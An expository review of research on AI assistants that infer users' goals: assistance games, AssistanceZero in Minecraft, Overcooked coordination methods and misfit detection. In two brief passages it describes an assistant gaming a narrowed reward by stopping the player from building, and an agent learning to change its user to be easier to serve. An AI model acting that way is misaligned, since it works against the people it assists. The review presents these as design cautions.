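Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game can be turned into a POMDP, and that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the agent's belief about θ. But each "action" in this POMDP has to specify the agent's move and what every possible type of user would do. With five moves for each player and 81 types, there are 5⁸² such actions, or about 2 × 10⁵⁷. Malik and colleagues reduced this number to five. While planning, their algorithm already has the agent's response to each user move, so it can compute the move each type of user would choose instead of searching over all the combinations. The method also works for users who are only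 noisily rational. The agent still has to plan over beliefs, so large games remain intractable.

An optimal pair of policies is also useful only if both players follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the user, and they leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching policies.

### Users who act and users who teach

An agent can misread its user if it is wrong about whether the user is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) illustrates this with a small building game. The game starts with one block on top of another. The user adds a block, and then the robot adds one. For a "wide" shape, both new blocks belong at the side. For a "tall" shape, one belongs at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong block subtracts 1.

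Consider first a user who merely acts. One who wants the wide shape must place a block at the side, while one who wants the tall shape is equally likely to choose the side or the top. If the robot's initial belief in "wide" is b, then a block at the side raises it to

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b)

At b = 20% this is only 33%, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the user starts on top instead, the robot becomes sure that the user wants the tall shape and adds a block at the side, which also produces a tall shape. Whenever b is below one third, a user who wants the wide shape cannot get it with any move, even by acting more consistently.

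A user who acts in order to teach avoids the ambiguous move. A person who wants the tall shape does better by starting on top, because the robot is then certain of the goal and less likely to make a mistake. If the robot is noisily rational, meaning that it sometimes makes mistakes, with a rationality parameter β^R of 1, and b is 20%, starting on top earns this person 1.76 on average, compared with 1.32 for starting at the side. A person who wants the wide shape still starts at the side, so starting there now signals "wide". A robot that expects teaching, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call *pragmatic*, can therefore be certain of the goal after one block.

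Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies if each goal has its own signalling actions and signalling does not reduce the user's reward. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. The paperclip example fails the second condition, since the user gives up a little reward to send the signal. The researchers tested the method by calculation on the block game, without human players.

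The signal misleads a pragmatic robot if the user isn't teaching. The table gives the average reward in the block game if 20% of users want the wide shape and the robot always takes the action it rates highest.

| | User merely acts | User teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects a user who merely acts | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot expects a user who teaches | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that, in any game with a shared reward, a robot that wrongly expects teaching (lower left cell) does no better than one that fails to notice it (upper right). The proof makes three comparisons. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a teaching user, so the lower right cell (2.0) is at least as high as the upper right (1.6). Teaching does not lower the reward with the other robot, so the upper right cell is at least as high as the upper left (1.6). That robot is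 also the best response to a user who merely acts, so the upper left cell is at least as high as the lower left (1.2).

Real teachers were hard to interpret too. Milli and Dragan used recordings of 60 people who walked through a grid with tiles of three colours, each safe or dangerous. Some knew that a learner would watch their route and earn them a bonus. Even with these people, the robot that expected no teaching inferred the dangerous colours at least as accurately as the pragmatic robot, which expected teaching, although the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation reduces the pragmatic robot's accuracy more. Letting the pragmatic robot estimate how much each person was teaching did not help.

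Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives its user more control, however accurate its model of the user is. The block game supports either side, depending on the developer's goal. With users who act without trying to teach, the pragmatic robot earns 1.2 on average and the robot that expects no teaching earns 1.6. But the second robot earns 0 with everyone who wants the wide shape, a regret of 2, while the pragmatic robot's largest regret is 1, with users who want the tall shape. Those users can also learn to start on top, whereas users who want the wide shape have no way to get it from the second robot.

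### AssistanceZero

Most assistance games solved earlier had around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger one, based on the building game Minecraft, in which a player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The player and the assistant can both move, place blocks and break them. An action earns 1 if it brings the building one step closer to the blueprint and −1 if it brings the building one step further away.

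The assistant trained with a simulated player, whose actions it saw. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly according to the rewards it earns. PPO failed because the rewards were too noisy. They depended partly on the player's actions, and even a sensible guess about the house was sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing or breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

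Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed helped slightly. However, Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this changes the goal dangerously, because the assistant could earn more reward by stopping the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

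1. a probability for each of the assistant's possible next actions;
2. an estimate of the total future reward;
3. for each position in the world, a probability for each kind of block that the blueprint might have there;
4. a probability for each action the player might take next.

The third output lets the network handle an enormous number of possible goals without listing whole houses. It outputs only ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers. Suppose it gives an empty position a 70% chance of being wood, 20% of being another block and 10% of being air. Placing wood there earns 1 if wood is right, 0 if another block belongs there and −1 if the position should stay empty, so the expected reward is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

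The assistant then uses *Monte Carlo tree search* to look ahead. Starting from the present history h, each simulation picks the assistant's action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Q(h, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that tried a from h, π(a | h) is the network's first output, N(h) is the number of simulations that have passed through h, N(h, a) is the number that chose a there, and c is a constant. The second term favours promising actions that few simulations have tried. The search then draws the player's next action from the fourth output, computes the expected reward from the third, and continues from the longer history. When it reaches a new history, it uses the network's estimate of future reward and passes the result back up the tree. The assistant usually chooses the action that the simulations chose most often. In training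 it ran 100 simulations for each decision, and the network learned to match the search's choices and to predict the actual blueprint, player actions and rewards.

Each simulated future includes the player's reaction and a new prediction of the house. Unlike hindsight optimisation, the search can therefore account for the assistant's remaining uncertainty later on, and for some actions revealing more than others. The assistant could not ask questions in this game, because its only actions were moving, placing, breaking and doing nothing.

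### Learning to imitate a player

The search is only useful if the simulated player behaves like a person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people. In half of them the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers used these recordings to compare three kinds of human model.

Models that only maximised reward built far too fast, completing at least 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Models that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions best, but their small errors accumulated, and the best of these models had built only 17% after five minutes. The third kind, called piKL, uses tree search to find actions that make progress, but starts from the imitation model's probabilities to keep its actions humanlike. The version trained on all 18 sessions reached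 44% after five minutes and predicted actions almost as well as pure imitation. Assistants trained with piKL models also worked best with the other human models, while those trained with reward-maximising models did worst.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on houses not used in training. The first table shows results over 1,000 games with an imitation model as the player. An action is the simulated player placing or breaking a block.

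| Assistant | Player's actions | House completed | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 70.8% | |
| PPO, standard version | 203 | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |

With the piKL model as the player, AssistanceZero reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house. An assistant that learned to imitate the experienced human helper built only 2.9%, and the player still needed 241 actions.

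AssistanceZero needed memory to help build the house. In a smaller comparison, the full version built 25.2% of the house, while a version without memory scored −0.6% on the same measure. Searching during the test made no difference. Using only the network's first output, the agent built 27.3% of the house, so by the end of training the network had already learned what the search could add.

### Sixteen real players

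Laidlaw and colleagues recruited 16 people for the human study and gave each a different house from the test set. Each person built their house once for practice and then four more times: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. People get faster when they rebuild the same house, so the researchers ordered the four conditions using a Latin square, which puts each condition in each position equally often. The players were not told which assistant they had.

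Players rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 ± 0.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 ± 0.3 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 ± 0.5 for the human expert (means with 90% confidence intervals). Players also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). Its responses to corrections impressed them. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

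This is good evidence that an agent can help strangers with a detailed goal it must infer from their actions, since the assistant received no rewards from these players and could not see the blueprint. However, the imitation-trained assistant was a weak competitor, and the study is too small to measure the benefit precisely. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test an agent that made the same predictions but used hindsight optimisation to choose its actions. The gain over PPO could therefore come mostly from predicting the house well, with planning under uncertainty adding little.

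The result depends on three things that developers often lack, one of which is a good model of the user. Recordings of only five people were enough to train an assistant that helped 16 others, but the whole task was placing and breaking blocks, and people may vary more in tasks that give them more freedom.

The assistant also relies on a known distribution of goals. The test houses were new to it but came from the same collection as the training houses. When a player breaks one block at the top of a wall, the assistant can infer the height of the whole wall because most houses in the collection have level walls. That inference would be wrong if the player wanted battlements.

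Training the assistant also required true rewards, which Laidlaw and colleagues could compute exactly by comparing each building with its blueprint. Few real tasks have a blueprint, and a developer who trained on a flawed substitute for the true reward would get an assistant that efficiently inferred the wrong goals. The players in the study also had blueprints, so their goals were complete and fixed before they started building. Someone who designs a house while building it doesn't yet have a θ for the assistant to infer.

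## Can an agent learn to adapt by training with many different partners?

AssistanceZero could hardly help without its memory, and it learned what to record there by training on many different houses. Developers can use the same approach for unfamiliar people. They train a network with varied partners, then freeze its weights and use its memory to store information about each new partner. Unlike a pool of stored best responses, this requires no list of user types and no formula for how each type behaves. Agents trained this way do well with strangers, including people, in the cooking game *Overcooked*. It is less clear how much they adapt to each partner, because one flexible way of playing can also suit many partners.

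### Memory in a network with frozen weights

A *recurrent network* carries a list of numbers, its memory m, from one step to the next:

m ← f_w(m, o)

Here o is what the agent has just observed, including the user's last move, and w stands for the network's weights. The policy chooses an action based on m. Developers freeze w before release, but m keeps changing as the user acts.

The network needs to store only one number in the earlier example, where apple lovers step toward the apples with probability 0.8 and pear lovers with probability 0.3. Suppose it adds 0.98 to this number after every step toward the apples and subtracts 1.25 after every step away. Both amounts are fixed weights. After three steps toward the apples, the stored number is 2.94, which is the logarithm of the 19 to 1 odds that Bayes' rule gave.

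In practice, training determines these amounts. Developers give the agent a new simulated user in each episode, clear its memory at the start, and adjust the weights to raise the total reward. If users need different treatment, a network that records early evidence about its user gets more reward later in the episode, so training favours it. If one response suits every training user, remembering things about them doesn't increase the reward, so training doesn't favour it.

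### Why the memory must not read the reward

Training an agent to adapt by having it work with many different partners is a form of *meta-reinforcement learning*. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) defines the usual problem as training a policy on a range of tasks so that it can adapt to a new task from that range with as little data as possible. Here, each user is a task. The agent learns slowly by changing its weights over thousands of users, and quickly by changing its memory while it works with one of them.

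Many such agents also take their latest reward as an input at each step, which would make a helper fail after deployment, when it receives no reward. In training, the helper could pick one apple, receive +1 or −1, and learn whether the user likes apples without ever watching the user. If the developer fills the missing input with zeros after deployment, the helper picks an apple, receives 0, and treats the user as indifferent to apples.

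Developers can still use rewards to guide the slow learning, because they adjust the weights before release. But the agent's memory should receive only what the agent will also observe after release. This excludes the reward and anything that reveals it, such as a score on the screen.

### Changing the weights without a reward

An agent can also keep changing its weights after deployment, although this normally requires rewards. *NoRML* ("No-Reward Meta Learning"; Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019) lets an agent do this without rewards when its goal stays the same but its surroundings change. In the paper's simplest example, the agent must move a point from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but a hidden force rotates every push. If the rotation is 90 degrees, pushing right moves the point up, and the agent can detect the rotation from this movement.

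NoRML builds on a method that looks for starting weights that a single update can tailor to a new task. The update normally uses rewards to score the agent's actions. In NoRML, a second network, A_ψ, supplies the scores by looking at the state before each action, the action itself and the state after it:

w′ = w + w_offset + α Σ A_ψ(s, a, s′) ∇_w log π_w(a | s)

The gradient on the right is the direction of change in the weights that makes action a more likely in state s. A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative score makes it less likely, while α sets the size of the change. The offset is the same for every task and lets the agent explore in one way and then act in another. During training, the algorithm adjusts the starting weights, the offset and the scoring network to increase the reward that the updated policy earns. After deployment, the agent applies the formula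 without any reward.

Yang and colleagues tested NoRML in simulation on the moving point, a cart that balances a pole using a faulty angle sensor, and a running robot with wiring errors. In most cases, NoRML produced a better policy than the method it builds on, even though that method had access to rewards.

NoRML's update works poorly with very little data. In *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Ada and Ugur (2024) train a model called a conditional neural process to simulate more. The model turns each observed step into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and uses the average to predict what any other action would do. The agent makes one real run, generates 24 simulated runs with the model, and applies the update to all 25.

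On the moving point task, where totals closer to zero are better, the new method scored −1.02. NoRML scored −11.49 with one real run and −1.20 with 25. On the pole-balancing task, with five observed steps to learn from, the new method scored 424 out of 500 and NoRML scored 145. On a simulated walking robot, the new method scored 1,845 and NoRML scored 1,609, but the advantage was unclear because the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

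Both studies varied the physics and kept the goal constant, so they resemble a case where users have different habits but want the same thing. A scoring network might also learn to recognise such habits, but neither study included a partner. Averaging the observations discards their order. This is harmless if a sensor has a constant fault, but it would hide a change in a user's behaviour.

### Overcooked and the problem of conventions

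Most research on training with varied partners uses a game that *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adapted from the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move around a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a plate and deliver the soup for 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Of the five standard kitchens, some are cramped, some have a loop that the cooks can walk in either direction, and one separates the cooks so that neither can make soup alone.

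The simplest way to train a cook is *self-play*, in which it practises with a copy of itself. Self-play has produced superhuman players of competitive games such as Go, where each improvement in the opponent exposes a new weakness. But in a cooperative game, the copies soon settle on a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and neither gains by trying another. If both have learned to walk clockwise around the kitchen, a partner who walks anticlockwise will block either one.

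The number of possible conventions can grow quickly. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different one of four destinations. There are 24 ways to assign the destinations. Agents trained by self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves but only 77 with agents from other training runs. Researchers call testing with separately trained agents *cross-play*, and often use it as an easier substitute for testing with people.

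### More varied partners and more varied kitchens

Carroll and colleagues dealt with this problem by training an agent with a human proxy, a model that imitates recorded human play. The proxy is closer to a person than a copy of the agent would be, but developers have to collect recordings first, and the proxy may behave oddly in situations the recordings don't cover.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the proxy with many artificial partners. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, first trains 32 agents by self-play from different random starting weights, so that they settle on different conventions. It saves a copy of each agent before training, when the agent earns half its final reward, and at the end of training. A new agent then trains with all 96 copies. Their weights stay frozen, so the new agent has to adjust to them.

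Agents did much better when they had also practised with the unskilled versions. Those that had practised only with fully trained partners delivered 4.7 soups per game with a human proxy, while those that had practised with all three versions delivered 10.6. With partners that acted on random, untrained weights, they delivered 1.0 and 8.6 soups respectively. In a study with 114 people, participants delivered more soups with a Fictitious Co-Play agent than with an agent trained by self-play or a human proxy (p < 0.001), and they preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner.

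Partners trained from different random starting weights can still learn the same conventions. In Kang and colleagues' four-destination task, an agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored only 236 in cross-play. They create more varied partners by penalising them for entering certain states, which forces them to find another way to do the task. An agent trained with these partners scored 957 in cross-play, close to the 982 it scored with copies of itself.

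Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchen instead of the partner. Their agent practised only with itself, in kitchens randomly generated from up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ possibilities. Because the positions of the pots and counters changed between kitchens, the agent couldn't rely on a memorised route and had to learn more general habits. Two methods that had trained in a single kitchen, including Fictitious Co-Play, scored zero on 100 new kitchens.

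Eighty people then played with these agents in two of the standard kitchens, which the agents had not seen in training. Teams with these agents scored higher than teams with Fictitious Co-Play agents trained in those kitchens (p < 0.001), but lower than teams with E3T agents. E3T trains an agent with partly random partners and teaches it to predict their actions. People still rated the agents trained across kitchens higher than the E3T agents and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents trained across kitchens may have lost points by accommodating people who played inefficiently.

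### Cross-Environment Co-Play

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. According to them, Jha and colleagues had already tried this without much success using standard networks. Their method, *Cross-Environment Co-Play*, has two training stages:

1. Several agents each learn by self-play across randomly generated kitchens, and the researchers save an early, a middle and a late version of each. Six agents supply 18 partners for the next stage, and two more agents are kept back for testing.
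2. A new agent, the cooperator, practises with these partners in randomly generated kitchens. The partners' weights stay frozen.

Each agent trained for 3 billion steps. The cooperator has a type of recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which learns what to keep in its memory and what to discard. It reads only the history of observations. One part of the network uses the memory to choose an action, and another uses the memory and the chosen action to predict the next state of the kitchen. Training maximises

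J − λL

J is the average reward over all kitchens and partners, L measures how badly the network predicts the next state, and λ sets the weight of L.

The prediction task teaches the network about its partner because the partner's move affects the next state. If the other cook is holding an onion beside a pot, the cooperator must judge whether the cook will drop it in to predict how many onions the pot will contain. The task provides a training signal at every step, whereas the team earns points for a soup only occasionally. When Zhang and colleagues removed the task, cross-play scores were clearly lower.

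Varying both partners and layouts helped in a simple foraging game, where two agents earned a reward only if they went to the same one of two goals and stayed there. Agents trained in a fixed layout failed when the goals moved. Agents trained by self-play across layouts coped with new goal positions but still formed conventions, so when the partner was also new, they earned only about half as much as agents trained with Cross-Environment Co-Play.

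In *Overcooked*, Zhang and colleagues tested their agents in the five standard kitchens, none of which had appeared in the agents' training. Cross-Environment Co-Play had the highest average score in cross-play and with human proxies, even though most rival methods had trained in those kitchens. Its partners scored 0.30 on a measure of how much partners' actions differ in the same state, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play (0.31) and below CoMeDi (0.43), a method that deliberately trains partners to use different conventions. The advantage therefore probably came more from the varied kitchens and the prediction task than from the range of partners.

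### Seventy-three people and six agents

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people online and assigned each to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, which both have a loop around a central counter. After a practice round, each person played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. The agents came from Cross-Environment Co-Play, Jha and colleagues' method, Fictitious Co-Play, and three other methods that train with varied partners. The researchers randomly drew each method's agent from eight trained separately, so an unusually good or bad training run could not decide the result.

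In both kitchens, teams scored significantly higher with Cross-Environment Co-Play than with any other method. After each game, people rated their partner on five-point scales. They rated the Cross-Environment Co-Play agents highest for adapting to them, and lowest for being frustrating and getting in the way.

This is good evidence that the agents work well with strangers in unfamiliar kitchens. The comparison did not include E3T, which had the highest scores in Jha and colleagues' study, so it does not show that Cross-Environment Co-Play would outscore every earlier method with people. It also did not include a version of the agent without memory, which would have shown how much the agent's adapting helped people.

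### Adapting to a partner or tolerating variety

An agent may do well with many partners because it responds differently to each, or because it has one way of playing that suits them all. People's ratings cannot distinguish these explanations. A cook who steps aside whenever someone approaches will seem considerate to everyone, but even a fixed policy can do this. Jha and colleagues suspect that their agents learned a general rule like this for avoiding collisions. Like Zhang and colleagues, they used the Coordination Ring kitchen in their human studies. Lauffer and colleagues found that a single response suits every skilled partner in that kitchen.

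Training a second agent without memory can show whether the first relies on what it has learned about its partner. If the second does just as well, the first was not relying on that knowledge. *Overcooked* suits this test because both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so there is little to remember apart from the partner's habits. Training a new agent is better than wiping the memory of a finished one, because a finished agent with no memory is in a situation it never encountered in training.

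Researchers can also test whether an agent adapts to its partner or merely tolerates different partners. They could pause two games in the same state, one with a beginner and one with an expert, and swap the agent's memories of the two games. An adaptive agent would start treating the beginner as an expert, and the team's score would fall if the adaptation had been useful. The swap would not change how a merely tolerant agent plays.

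In the third test, researchers record many games without interfering with the agent, then compare how it acts in the same state with different partners. Zhang and colleagues did this after checking whether the agent's memory contained any information about its partner.

To check the cooperator's memory, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from it whether the partner was an early, middle or late version. The classifier did better than chance, and improved as the game went on. The same check on an agent trained with Jha and colleagues' method did not show this. When Zhang and colleagues applied the classifier to games with people, those it labelled "late" reported the most experience with *Overcooked* on average, although the labels matched reported experience only loosely. The cooperator also predicted people's next moves better than chance, and did so more accurately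 in games with higher scores.

A classifier can find information in a memory that the agent never uses. The memory may also reflect the state of the kitchen, since more soup gets made with a skilled partner. Comparing actions in the same state deals with both problems. Zhang and colleagues recorded 8,000 games with partners of each skill level and picked out the states that an agent had visited more than ten times at every level, ignoring the first ten steps of each game. For each such state s they calculated

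I(s) = ⅓ Σ_k KL( π(· | s, k) ‖ π̄(· | s) )

Here k is the partner's skill level, π(· | s, k) is how often the agent took each action with partners at that level, π̄ is the average over the three levels, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the agent acts the same way with everyone, I(s) is zero. If it always goes either up or left, and goes up 80% of the time with early partners, 50% with middle ones and 20% with late ones, I(s) is about 0.19 bits.

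Even an agent that ignored its partner would show small differences by chance, because it visits some states only a few times. Zhang and colleagues therefore shuffled the skill labels among the games 1,000 times and recalculated the differences each time. The real differences were larger than the shuffled ones for every agent in all five kitchens (p < 0.001).

In one example from Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, the upper pot contains two onions, and the nearer pot on the right contains one. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually drops its onion into the nearer pot, which is quicker if the partner adds the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to carry the onion to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

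This is the strongest evidence here that such an agent adapts to its partner, because a merely tolerant agent would respond the same way in an identical state. The agent may not be recognising skill itself, though, since its memory might instead reflect how long the game has lasted or how often it has been stuck. Swapping the agent's memories between two games at the same point in each would help to separate these explanations. The result also comes from artificial partners and does not show how many points the differences in response are worth.

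### Choosing among separate skills

*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) makes it easier to see when an agent changes its response. A recurrent "manager" receives observations of the game and selects one of five or six skills. A second policy carries out that skill until the agent ends it. Without a further incentive, the skills tend to become the same, so the second policy earns a bonus when its actions under the chosen skill differ from its average behaviour over all skills.

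The agent practised with 16 simulated partners that varied in style and ability. It scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play in all five standard kitchens, both with new simulated partners and with a human proxy. Ahmad and colleagues then compared it with an earlier method that also selects skills, using data from 24 people. Average scores rose in every kitchen. They rose from 80 to 118 in a small shared room and from 20 to 35 in the kitchen that separates the cooks. These averages imply gains of 30% to 75%, but the paper's text reports 22% to 47%. The smallest rise, from 46 to 60, is worth less than one extra soup, and the paper gives no measure of uncertainty for the averages.

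In recorded games, people moved in different patterns when the agent used different skills. This suggests that the agent may adapt to its partner, but the bonus rewards skills for being different from one another, whether or not the difference helps a partner. A better test would compare the manager's choices in the same state with different people.

### Is Overcooked a good test?

An agent can fail with a new partner simply because the partner leads it into situations it has never seen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Every button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. If Bob has practised with an Alice who always uses the same button, he fails when a new Alice presses another. Yet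 he could guess correctly without a shared convention or any knowledge of Alice, because the odd-even rule works for every button.

Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty in *Overcooked* is of this kind. They trained ten agents by self-play, then another ten that started their practice games from situations reached when different agents played together. The second ten still practised only with copies of themselves, so they could not learn one another's conventions. The table shows average scores for both groups.

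| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own copy | Ordinary self-play: strangers | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two of the five kitchens, agents had no trouble playing with strangers. In the other three, starting from unfamiliar situations greatly improved scores with strangers, even though the agents had trained only with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues conclude that *Overcooked* is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. The evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination, where the gap between scores with copies and with strangers almost disappeared. Gaps of 71 and 44 points remained in Coordination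 Ring and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens that Zhang and colleagues used with people, so conventions may still matter there.

### Kitchens that require adaptation

Gessler and colleagues built a new version of the game in which the cooks see only part of the kitchen and the recipe changes. Only a cook near a particular sign can see the current recipe, and delivering the wrong dish can lose points. There are three kinds of kitchen. In "Grounded Coordination", a cook can give up points to press a button that reveals the recipe. In "Test-Time Protocol Formation", the cooks have no button, but they see a signal when a delivery succeeds and can use it to work out a shared code during the game. In "Demo Cook", there is neither a button nor a signal, so the uninformed cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other cook puts in the pot.

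Every method that Gessler and colleagues tested in these kitchens, including Fictitious Co-Play, did badly with unfamiliar partners. They concluded that researchers needed new algorithms for agents that adapt during play.

Language models that write programs have since made that conclusion outdated. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write a policy as code that would work with independently written partners. Each model had two hours to revise its program and could test it only against copies of itself. The finished program played without further help from the model. It used its own observations and a private memory, so it could adapt with fixed code, much as a recurrent network adapts with fixed weights.

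The table gives average scores with strangers, which are either agents from other training runs of the same method or programs from separate sessions with the same model. The second column shows the best of the four methods that Gessler and colleagues tested.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
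| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation, simple | −81 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation, wide | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |

Chirra and colleagues found code in the programs that signals a convention, detects when the partner departs from it, and then tries to establish a new one. Programs written by different models also worked well together. Some of this success may come from shared knowledge, since the models were trained on similar text. However, GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens when asked, and the programs also did well in two new kitchens that the researchers designed.

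The test-time kitchens are weaker evidence for agents that receive no reward, because a signal that a delivery succeeded gives the cook almost as much information as a reward would. Demo Cook is closer to the problem of an unknown user. One cook knows what is wanted, and the other has to infer it from the first cook's behaviour, with no feedback on whether it was right. But the recipe always comes from a fixed set, and a cook that identifies it knows exactly which dish earns points. Chirra and colleagues did not test the programs with people.

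The agents that played with people had an even simpler task in this respect, since every partner wanted as much soup as possible. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs "a known and fixed reward function" and does not infer human preferences in general. Developers could train a memory to track preferences as well as skill, but they would need simulated users who want different things and show it in their behaviour as real people do.

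## What happens when the user fits no known type, changes, or reacts to the agent?

Most of the methods described so far suit a user who behaves like one of the types the developer prepared for, keeps the same preferences throughout, and acts as if the agent were not there. Real users may do none of these things. An agent that receives no reward can still check whether its predictions are failing, and it can stay uncertain enough to adapt when the user changes. Users who react to the agent are harder to handle, because no learning algorithm does well with every such user, and an agent that can influence its user may learn to make the user easier to serve.

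### Certainty about the wrong type

The agent in the earlier example knows only two types of user: apple lovers, who step toward the apples with probability 0.8, and pear lovers, who do so with probability 0.3. Suppose its new user cares about neither fruit and wanders at random. After 100 steps, 50 in each direction, the agent calculates by Bayes' rule that the odds are about 800,000 to 1 that this user is a pear lover.

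Both types describe the user badly, but "pear lover" fits slightly better. A step toward the apples and a step away have a joint probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for a pear lover and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for an apple lover. Each such pair of steps multiplies the odds in favor of "pear lover" by 0.21/0.16, or about 1.31, so longer observation only makes the agent more confident in a wrong type.

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, point out that such beliefs rank the types against one another and do not measure whether any of them is true. The same 100 steps are strong evidence that something is wrong, since a real pear lover would take 50 or more of them toward the apples only about once in 45,000 tries. Bayes' rule cannot make use of this evidence unless the agent's set of types includes one that explains the steps better.

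A developer can add a third type that steps at random. After the same 100 steps, the odds favour this type over "pear lover" by about 6,100 to 1, and the developer can have the agent respond to it cautiously, such as by leaving all fruit alone. This helps only with users whose behaviour looks random. If someone walks to the apple tree every day for the shade, the agent would still classify them as an apple lover.

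A wrong type can also be harmless. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the task ends once the agent chooses the same side as its partner, who alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent considers two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each predicts only about half of the partner's moves, but both predict "right" on the second move, so the agent succeeds by then whichever type it believes in. But if its only type is a partner who alternates starting with right, the agent always expects to succeed and always picks the wrong side.

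Albrecht and colleagues prove that an agent planning with wrong types has the same chance of finishing the task within any time limit as an agent that knows the true types, provided both move between equivalent situations with the same probabilities. Standard software can check this condition, but only if it is given the true types. A developer can therefore use the check when testing an agent with simulated users, but a deployed agent cannot use it for a user whose type is unknown.

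### Detecting a misfit

An agent can test its model of the user while it works. In Albrecht and colleagues' method, the agent uses the model to simulate what the user would have done in each situation so far, then scores the real and simulated records by how well they fit the model. It simulates about 50 more records to learn how much the scores vary by chance, and rejects the model if the real record would be very unusual under it (p < 0.01).

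Even a simple test of this sort would detect the wandering user. After 40 steps, 20 in each direction, the p-value for "pear lover" is about 0.006, so the agent would reject that type even though Bayes' rule gives it a probability of 99.6%.

Albrecht and colleagues tested their method in 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, with partners that chose actions at random according to changing probabilities. The agent's model was correct in half of the interactions. With most ways of scoring the records, the agent almost always accepted correct models and rejected wrong ones. A score based only on how often the partner used each action was very poor at rejecting wrong models, because all these partners used every action about equally often in the long run.

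The test missed more wrong models when the partners reacted to the agent. A model may correctly predict a partner's reactions to everything the agent has done so far and still be wrong about reactions to actions the agent has never tried. Detection improved when the agent acted at random, because this exposed more of the partner's behaviour, but few users would tolerate random actions from an assistant.

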